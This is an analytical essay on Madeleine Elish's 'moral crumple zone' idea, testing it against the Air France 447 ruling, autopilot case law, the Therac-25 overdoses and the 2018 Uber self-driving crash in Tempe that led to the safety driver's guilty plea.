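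But the ruling also supports the part of her argument that was most open to challenge, the claim that operators take too much of the blame. The appeal court considered the technical evidence and rejected the defence that only the pilots were at fault. Daniele Lamy, who heads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said afterwards that the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The main French pilots' union, SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, wrote in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that nobody could now reduce the crash to an isolated human error. The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but the court's findings support it on this point.

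The companies still had some protection from blame. They were convicted seventeen years after the crash, and the fine amounts to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Relatives told reporters that the real stake was the companies' reputations. Analysts quoted by Insurance Journal did not expect the verdict to change how regulators see the crash, and the BEA's list of causes, with its five entries about the crew, is still the official technical account.

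## How Elish formed the concept, 2015–2019

Elish came to study pilots through the debate over driverless cars. In early 2015, legal writers were predicting a crisis because it was unclear who would be responsible for a crash if no human was driving. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a working paper for the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, Elish and Hwang (2015) examined how American law had dealt with two older devices, the aircraft autopilot and cruise control. They thought a crisis was unlikely because courts and regulators had fitted both devices into existing law with little trouble, mostly by continuing to hold the human responsible.

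### Autopilots and cruise control in American law

Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew an aircraft successfully in 1913, and by 1916 a newspaper was announcing that a similar device made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic controlled by a programme on punched cards. *Time* magazine reported that most of the crew had little to do and played cards and read. Because machines were doing so much of the flying, Elish and Hwang would have expected the law to shift some responsibility for crashes to their designers, but they found little sign that it had.

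When autopilot cases began to reach the courts in the 1950s, plaintiffs typically sued the airline, even if they suspected the autopilot. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a faulty autopilot threw an aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. A jury found for the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict because the airline had not proved that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot by knocking an unguarded switch. The court cleared the manufacturer, Bendix, reasoning that the warning in its manual about accidental operation amounted to a guard.

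Other pilots lost in court because they had left the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States*, a small aeroplane crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Manufacturers sometimes lost too. A federal appeal court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft because good evidence showed that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Crashes usually destroy such evidence, though, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely beat an autopilot manufacturer.

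These cases support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In *Nelson*, the airline had to answer for the fault, which is quite different from blaming a pilot, because an airline chooses and maintains its equipment. The pilot in *Klein* was flying without the autopilot, so he had not lost control to a machine. *Klein* does show that automation can add to an operator's duties, because once a plane had an autopilot, leaving it off could count as negligence.

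The clearest evidence is an American regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, under which the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The current text, in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, also lets the pilot break other flight rules in an emergency as far as the emergency requires. The rule makes no exception for automation. Elish and Hwang read the case law as holding the pilot, and usually the airline too, responsible unless someone can prove a defect or negligence by the manufacturer. On their reading, this applies whether the pilot uses the autopilot, ignores it, misuses it or acts wrongly because it supplied false information.

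A rule like this makes sense as a statement of role responsibility, because someone on board has to make the final decisions and the rule gives that person authority along with the duty. It becomes unfair when people treat it as proof that the pilot deserves blame, especially if the pilot acted on false information.

Accident investigations show a similar pattern. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off, and the official report listed pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. According to the same report, supervisors had put the aircraft into service without working out how much fuel it used, and its fuel gauge had not worked properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error, although cockpits were becoming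 more automated and flying was getting safer. That statistic is weaker evidence than the Electra case. If better engineering removes mechanical failures, crew errors will make up a larger share of the remaining accidents, even if investigators judge every accident fairly.

Courts ruled similarly in smaller cases involving cruise control. In 1969 a New Jersey motorist, Milton Packin, appealed against a speeding ticket on the grounds that the cruise control had been driving. The court held that a driver who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving. That seems right, since a driver using simple cruise control picks the speed and can brake at any time. A person who remains responsible for an automated machine is therefore not always blamed unfairly.

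Elish and Hwang called the human operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs liability for actions that are spread through the whole system. They predicted that the overseers of driverless cars would be in the same position, even as marketing presented the cars as autonomous. Their remedy was strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Manufacturers would have to pay when a system worked as designed but behaved in ways its users could not have expected, unless they had made clear how it worked and given users adequate means to step in. The argument depends on how much users know. Unlike pilots, who train for years, car buyers have very little training and rely on advertising to judge the risk.

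### The argument of 2016 and 2019

Elish presented the first version of the crumple zone paper in April 2016 at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics. According to the abstract in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the paper covered aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, and used "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones" as alternative names for the same people. Her doctoral dissertation, *24/7* (Elish, 2018), drew on fourteen months of fieldwork with people involved in US Air Force drone operations. But the 2019 journal article has no warfare case. It relies mainly on Three Mile Island and Flight 447, then turns to self-driving cars.

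The argument of the 2019 article has four steps:

1. Many people and machines share control of a complex system. Designers decide what the operator can see, managers decide how to maintain the system, regulators decide what to inspect, and software does much of the work.
2. Responsibility does not spread in the same way. The law and public opinion still look for one person in charge, as the pilot-in-command rule does.
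3. When the system fails, the press and official reports single out the operator. In practice, "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.
4. The technology keeps its reputation. People come to see the machine as sound and the operator as its faulty part.

The two accidents support the first step well, since designers and managers contributed heavily to the operators' mistakes in both cases. The second step rests mostly on the research from 2015, and the third on a small number of headlines and quotations. The last step has the least support. Elish writes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, so the operators can't have shielded it very much. The claim is more plausible for individual companies. Babcock & Wilcox could at least blame the operators when the plant's owner sued it.

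### How a working autopilot leaves only the pilot to blame

Elish also describes how blame can reach the operator without anyone intending it. The process starts with certification, in which regulators approve an autopilot as equipment that works under stated conditions. American rules require that the pilot be able to disconnect it quickly or overpower it by hand. Guidance from 2011 adds a test in which the pilot recognises a malfunction but waits before correcting it. The aircraft must stay safe through a delay of three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in manoeuvres or on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures.

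Suppose an autopilot meets conditions it cannot handle, disconnects and gives the pilot the specified time to take over. It has worked as certified. If the aircraft then crashes, an investigator looking for the part that failed will rule out the autopilot and settle on the pilot, even though the cause may have been the handoff problem that Bainbridge described. According to Elish, no certificate covers what happens between the autopilot and the pilot. She concludes that on Flight 447 "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

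This is the paper's best argument because it doesn't depend on careless journalists or on companies trying to protect themselves, but it needs some correction. The guidance with the three-second test applies to small aeroplanes, not to airliners like the A330. The pilots were also not the only part of Flight 447 that failed, since the speed probes had iced up.

Certification also took some account of the pilots, since Airbus's "major" rating for a sudden loss of airspeed relied on trained crews. The safety case therefore depended on the pilots handling the failure, but nobody had made sure that their training prepared them for it. That arguably makes their position worse than Elish describes.

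*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI, quoting Elish's sentence about certification and giving the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs a patient should not take. People blame the nurse, who has become the human in the loop, for not catching the mistake. The nurse's position is in one respect harder than the pilot's, because an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, while a chatbot may give no sign that one answer needs more checking than the rest. Elish had asked in 2019 how anyone could certify a deep learning system, which has no clear boundaries, and left the question for future research.

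### Therac-25, where the operator escaped blame

Elish offers one counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with X-rays or a beam of electrons. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, counts six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The two best documented happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct them almost keystroke by keystroke in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

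On 21 March 1986 a man came in for his ninth treatment, which was supposed to deliver 180 rads of radiation to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings, and the screen showed that the machine had verified them and was ready. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. As she normally did after a pause, she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

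The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed the key. She was outside the shielded treatment room and couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put his dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. He died five months later. (Elish writes that the machine physically released a low dose, but it was only the display that showed one.)

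The fault arose from the timing of two parts of the program. One read the chosen mode and set up the beam for it, while the other positioned equipment in the beam's path. If the operator changed the mode quickly enough, only the second part acted on the change. The machine was then set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and the software apparently had no check for this. Experienced operators were the most likely to trigger the fault because they typed fastest.

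The operator could not have worked out this explanation from what she saw. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, the operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. One operator involved in an overdose testified that faults were common. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of forty dose-rate malfunctions on some days. It is hard to blame anyone for pressing the key to proceed in those conditions.

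The manufacturer, AECL, denied that overdoses had occurred, which was the only reason it did not blame the operators. In February 1986, after a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns, the company wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused them. At Tyler, its engineers failed to reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem, which an independent firm then ruled out. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

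This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated the fault himself. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and after much effort the two found that "Malfunction 54" appeared when she edited the settings quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him how fast to type. In June the *New York Times* ran an Associated Press story that blamed the overdoses on a "Computer Mistake".

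Elish gives three reasons why no moral crumple zone formed here. First, the harm emerged slowly, so inquiries had already faulted the manufacturer by the time the press reported it. (She says the press reports came nearly two years after the first overdose, but they came after about one.) Second, the operator could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Third, the machine had failed to do what its designers intended, whereas she thinks the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed.

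| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 | Therac-25 at Tyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the operator could know** | That something was wrong, with some clues to a leak, but not the valve's position or the water level over the core | That the speeds were unreliable at first; later, correct speeds and a long stall warning | Only an unexplained code and a reading that showed too little radiation |
| **What the operator could do** | Leave the emergency injection running, against their training | Push the nose down | Refuse to restart the beam, but not prevent the first dose |
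| **Did the system work as designed?** | Partly: the automatic shutdown and injection worked, but a relief valve jammed | Partly: the autopilot disconnected as intended, but only after the probes iced up | No: the software allowed two conflicting settings |
| **Who took the blame first?** | The operators | The pilots, in the 2012 coverage that Elish cites | The computer, after the manufacturer had denied any overdose |

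The comparison doesn't fit her third reason very well, because parts failed in all three cases. It may matter more that Hager, with the operator's help, could produce the Therac-25 fault whenever he wanted. Nobody could demonstrate a misleading control room or an unsuitable training course so simply, and the pilots of Flight 447 were not alive to explain what they had seen.

The table also allows a reading less favourable to Elish, in which a fair-minded public might have reached roughly the same verdicts. The pilots, who had the most direct control, took the blame, while the operator who could know the least escaped it. Three Mile Island counts against this reading, since the operators there had poor information and were still blamed in the headlines.

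The Therac-25 coverage did not put the blame in quite the right place either. Most accounts blamed a software error and stopped there, which Leveson and Turner call misleading and even dangerous. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses. The more serious mistake was to build a machine that depended on software for its safety. Blaming the computer spared the operator, but it also helped to hide the people who had made that decision, as Nissenbaum had warned.

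### Crumple zones and scapegoats

Elish writes that a moral crumple zone is "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat", because automated systems deflect responsibility in "unique and structural ways". She doesn't develop the point at length, but the difference seems to be that a moral crumple zone exists before the accident, and whoever happens to be on duty occupies it. The pilot-in-command rule and the certification process had put pilots in that position long before Flight 447 took off. People choose a scapegoat after something has gone wrong, and they may choose someone who had nothing to do with it. The moral crumple zone also seems to protect the standing of a technology, whereas a scapegoat usually protects other people.

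Some readers have treated the scapegoat and the moral crumple zone as the same thing. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, for example, summarises Elish as arguing that humans become "the scapegoat or crumple zone". The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An honest investigation might clear a scapegoat, but the next operator would still have the same displays and the same few seconds to react.

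In real cases, accident and intention often overlap. The 2016 abstract described the operator as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 article leaves "intended" out of that description but still states that the operator's position can arise accidentally or intentionally. When Airbus and Air France told a court that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash, they were deliberately using the position in which the system had already put the pilots.

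The word "unique" is harder to defend. In 1934 investigators blamed the pilot of the Electra, although his fuel gauge had not worked properly and his supervisors had not done their job. That case did not involve automation. Human-error researchers had also been studying the problem for decades, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) points out. Elish mainly added an account of how automation worsens the habit of blaming operators, by taking over most of the control while leaving a human formally in charge.

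### Her own limits, and two weak points

Elish claims less in the article than popular accounts suggest. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) summarised it as showing that humans absorb "all legal and moral responsibility" for algorithmic accidents, however small their part. Elish writes mainly about how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She says that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone, and adds in a footnote that she is not arguing against automation, which has made flying much safer. She also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

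These limits are in some tension with her definition, in which the operator bears the brunt of both moral and legal responsibility. No operator stood trial over either accident. Elish suggests that perceptions can influence the law through news stories and accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Both are plausible, but her two main cases do not show either happening.

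A more basic problem is that Elish calls blame "misattributed" without saying what a correct attribution would be. At one point she defines the problem as operators being blamed for accidents "not entirely in their control", but almost every accident meets that condition. A driver who runs a red light does not control whether another car is crossing, but he still deserves blame if he hits it.

Between 2015 and 2017 Google published accident records that attributed almost all of its self-driving test cars' collisions, many of them rear-end crashes, to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected, which would make the drivers behind them moral crumple zones too. Perhaps they were, but drivers are also supposed to leave enough room to stop. Without a standard for how much blame those drivers deserved, it is impossible to tell whether they got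 too much.

Later work supplies parts of a standard. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) also says that the operator nearest to an accident is often not the most culpable person, and it tries to identify when blaming them would be unfair. It asks, for example, whether the job was too demanding or gave the operator conflicting duties. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) instead tries to measure causal responsibility, as how much an operator adds to what the automation would have produced anyway. If an alarm system is so much more accurate than the operator that a rational person would always obey it, the operator's share is zero, even though they are in the loop.

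That measure would be useful for a control room in which staff follow the alarms by rote. It would help much less with the pilots of Flight 447, whose actions the automation had not dictated. A person's causal share also does not settle how much blame they deserve, a question on which philosophers disagree too. Still, even by a rough standard based on what the operators knew and could have done, Elish's two main cases differ in that the Three Mile Island crew fit her description well and the pilot who held Flight 447 in a stall fits it only in part.

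The other weakness is how she chose her cases. Both accidents were already famous examples of complex systems failing, and she picked them to illustrate the concept, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often. Perrow's objection that accident investigators look only at failures also applies to her choice of cases. Testing the idea properly would mean collecting failures of automated systems without knowing in advance who was blamed, then counting how often it was the operator.

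To her credit, Elish discusses one case in which the operator did not take the blame. She could have discussed others. The 2015 paper had mentioned in a footnote that Toyota offered several settlements over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, while denying that it had designed them negligently. Because she discusses only one counterexample, and it differs from the main cases in several respects, readers cannot tell which difference kept the operator from being blamed.

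The 2019 article opens with a case that, unlike all of these, was still unresolved. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. When Elish published, the safety driver, who was paid to sit behind the wheel and take over when the car made a mistake, was facing possible criminal charges.

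## The Uber test car in Tempe and its safety driver, 2018–2023

The pedestrian who died was Elaine Herzberg, 49, who had been camping on the streets around Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez, then 44. Elish wrote about them before federal investigators had finished their work. The fullest account of the crash came later, in the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Like the BEA in France, the Board states that it does not assign fault or blame, but its findings reflect badly on both Vasquez and Uber.

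### From first detection to impact

Shortly before ten on the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, the car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the nearest crosswalk, 380 feet further on, but the median also had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to cross. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which the Board thought had possibly impaired her judgement.

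The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its classification and earlier positions. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary.

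Two design choices made Herzberg's path very hard to predict. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one.

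| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; the new classification has no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
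| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, again without a history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

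The system had been detecting Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. It reported no sensor failures during the trip. Uber also knew that people jaywalked. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber designed the system to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, a delay it called "action suppression". It defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for something that was not there. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and find another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over. But the system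 did not alert the driver when the delay began.

If the danger remained after that second, the system would brake up to its limit, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. Vasquez therefore got her first alert a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The late recognition probably mattered more than the lost second. The system also limited how quickly its braking could build up. So by a rough calculation, even if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. The rule against braking to soften an impact is still hard to defend, because a slower impact is less likely to kill.

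The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems working, using twenty variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

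Uber had real technical reasons for switching off Volvo's systems, but it could have resolved them. By the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Before the crash, it had switched off one safeguard without fully replacing it and relied on the safety driver to make up for what was missing.

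### The safety driver's job

At first, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. According to *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Wired's account of the crash and its aftermath, the two also talked constantly, checking that the system had detected what the person at the wheel could see.

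In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet to simplify recording, and it told the Board that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Employees told Wired that managers were pressing them to "crush miles", and some had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more driving. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, said that companies typically used a single driver only for more mature software and that his colleagues in training were very uneasy about the change.

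A solo driver had to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, watch the road and the system, and note anything unusual on the tablet. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving per shift and required a break only after four and a half hours. It paid about $20 to $24 an hour, a good wage for the area, and many drivers were proud of the work.

The handoff problem was particularly severe in this job because the driver had to judge whether the car was about to make a mistake. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report supporting the agency's final report, Uber expected the driver to intervene in an emergency if a collision was imminent, but not if the system had simply misjudged the situation. A driver who saw a pedestrian ahead therefore had perhaps two seconds, and very little information,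 to work out whether the car had detected her too.

Monitoring also gets harder as a system improves. People watch a system less carefully when it seldom fails, which the Board called "automation complacency." Automation bias is a related problem in which people trust a particular output too much. Google had seen such complacency in 2013, when it let employees use self-driving cars for their commutes. It had told them to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks.

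Uber had a camera pointing at each driver and could dismiss drivers who broke its rule against using phones. But nobody watched the video live, and supervisors checked it only occasionally afterwards, usually because someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught eighteen drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Two of the dismissed drivers told Wired that they would not have picked up their phones if a second person had still been in the car.

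These cases show that Uber knew some drivers were looking at their phones, even if it did not know how many. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He complained that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that cars were being damaged nearly every other day, and he urged the company to put a second person back in each car.

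### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez had no disciplinary record at Uber and had received a bonus for her work in late 2017. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The Board found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed video of her at work.

Before Vasquez left the garage that night, the camera recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it low in the centre console, out of the camera's view. On public roads, she looked down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the first lap, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. The last look began about six seconds before the impact, just before the system first detected Herzberg, and ended with about a second left. She braked only after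 the car had hit Herzberg.

Police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that Vasquez's personal phone had been playing *The Voice*, a television talent show, from 9:16 to 9:59. The crash happened at 9:58. Vasquez had told the Board's investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that point.

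LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports a different account from her lawyers. They said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records fit this account too, because they establish that the show was playing but not that she was watching it. But the account conflicts with what she had told investigators and with the Board's conclusion that the phone in the console was her personal one, and the evidence was never tested at trial.

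On either account she was not watching the road, but the difference affects how much she deserves blame. Reading messages from work is less obviously selfish than watching television, and if Uber expected drivers to keep up with those messages during drives, it would share the fault.

The NTSB and the police both examined whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead and had just entered the lane beside the car's. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. Allowing for the bend and the street lighting, it estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and respond. The police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of her.

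Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the police ignored evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than people driving ordinary ones. This is a good reason to be less confident in the estimates. The Board worked out what an attentive driver could have done, but a safety driver might have lost a second or more waiting to see whether the car would brake. The objection helps Vasquez less, because she was looking down and never had to decide whether to wait.

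About nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had alerted her when it first detected something in the road, she might well have had time to stop, but a system that alerted her to every object would have been useless. A camera that sounded a chime when she looked away for several seconds would have been more practical. Uber installed such cameras after the crash, with automatic reports to the driver's supervisor, and went back to putting two people in each car. Either the camera or a second person in the car would probably have interrupted her well before the second lap on 18 March.

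### The Board's probable cause

The NTSB named a single probable cause: the safety driver did not monitor the road or the car's driving system, because her own phone kept drawing her eyes away during the whole trip. It then listed factors that had contributed to the crash:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber's oversight of its safety drivers was ineffective.
- Uber had no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency among them.
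- Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

The Board attributed the first three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division, which had more than a thousand employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona required a written statement from companies that tested without a person in the car, but no application or safety plan from those that tested with one. The state evidently treated the safety driver's presence as a safeguard in itself, without asking whether she could do the job.

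Most of the Board's analysis is about Uber and the regulators, so its probable cause can seem surprising. The Board described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Visual Expert argues that the conclusion directly contradicts this analysis. This slightly overstates the conflict, because a typical failure can still cause a crash. But because the failure was typical, the probable cause is a poor guide to blame. If most people in a job would eventually stop paying attention, the employer who designed the job bears much of the responsibility when one of them does.

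Complacency also explains only part of what Vasquez did. It accounts well for a driver's attention drifting after dozens of uneventful laps, but less well for her starting a television programme a few minutes before driving onto a public road, or putting a phone where she could glance at it. She was not at the end of a long shift either. She had been driving for about 45 minutes, and her longest look away came roughly a quarter of an hour after she reached the public road. Past experience may have taught her that the car could manage without her, but she still chose to bring a distraction when her job was to pay attention.

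In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, also attributed complacency to Uber's managers. He wrote that they had dropped the second person from the car because everything was going so well. The managers had records of eighteen drivers caught with their phones and months to reconsider the decision, while Vasquez's many lapses each lasted seconds.

The report confirms much of Elish's argument. Many people shared control of the car, and engineers and managers far from Tempe took the decisions that made Vasquez's inattention so dangerous. There is also a close parallel to Elish's point about certification. The braking system worked as Uber had designed it, so an investigator looking only for a failed part would have blamed Vasquez alone. The Board criticised the design as well.

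In other respects the case fits Elish's argument badly. Vasquez's instruments did not mislead her, as they had misled the crew at Three Mile Island, and her training had not taught her to do the wrong thing. She could have stopped the car by touching the brake. The technology's reputation also suffered, since Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within eight days and the company gave up its plan to launch a driverless taxi by the end of 2018. Vasquez could not, however, control the design of the job or the lack of any other safeguard if she did it badly.

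### From "not at fault" to a guilty plea

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber "would likely not be at fault". MediaPost's *Self-Driving Uber Car Not At Fault, Say Early Police Findings* reports that in the same interview she said she would not rule out charges against the safety driver. A day later she told the Arizona Republic that the crash had been "unavoidable". She based her opinion on dark video from the car, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The Board's investigators later visited the road at night and found that a person could see much farther than the video showed.

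Moir's remarks look like a moral crumple zone forming within a day, because they apparently cleared the company but left the operator under suspicion. They don't fit the concept perfectly, since an unavoidable crash would have cleared Vasquez too. Moir told Wired that she received many angry emails accusing her of complicity in Uber's testing and of blaming Herzberg for her own death.

On 21 June 2018 the Tempe police chief's own detectives contradicted her in a report that called the crash "entirely avoidable". They sought a manslaughter charge against Vasquez, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. The release of the Hulu records turned the press's attention from Uber to Vasquez. Some of the coverage cruelly dwelt on her old criminal conviction, and online commenters insulted her for being transgender, though neither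 had any bearing on how well she had watched the road.

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber on what the law firm Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign. They passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in Yavapai County. In a letter dated 4 March, Polk (2019) told them, without giving reasons, that after "a very thorough review" her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

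Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so Polk returned the case. She added that the video probably did not show events accurately and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The only further inquiry she proposed was therefore about Vasquez. She wrote the letter eight months before the Board published its findings on Uber's safety culture, and nothing in the later history of the case suggests that prosecutors reexamined the company.

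There were plausible reasons not to charge Uber. The Board noted that federal rules did not require the Volvo systems that Uber had switched off. Arizona had invited the testing and imposed almost no conditions on it, which would have made a prosecution difficult. But a company can be negligent without breaking a specific rule, and because Polk did not explain her decision, nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered this.

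In August 2020 Maricopa County prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, which indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She faced four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, answered that Uber should share the blame, because it had put her in the car without a second employee and a crash was bound to happen eventually. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The judge, David Garbarino, gave her three years of supervised probation, as the plea agreement provided.

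The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for any economic loss to the victims and to get permission before leaving the state. It did not decide whether the offence would be a felony or a misdemeanour. Until the court decided, the offence would count as a felony for some purposes, including her right to own a gun.

### Her fault and Uber's

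Vasquez clearly did something wrong. Her main duty was plainly to watch the road, although Brady's description of the job was not quite right, since Vasquez also had to record events on the tablet, a task someone else had once done. She had trained to watch the road, knew the rule about phones, and needed no unusual skill to look up. Some of her former colleagues had little sympathy for her. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph while on duty, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers.

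Her lawyer's argument is still strong when applied to Uber. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, but Uber was running forty cars in Arizona on up to eight shifts a day, with one person in each and almost nobody checking on them. Its software could not reliably predict the path of someone crossing mid-block. Under those conditions, some driver was likely to look away at the wrong moment eventually. Replacing Vasquez with a more careful person would have made that car safer but done little about the risk across the fleet, which only Uber could reduce.

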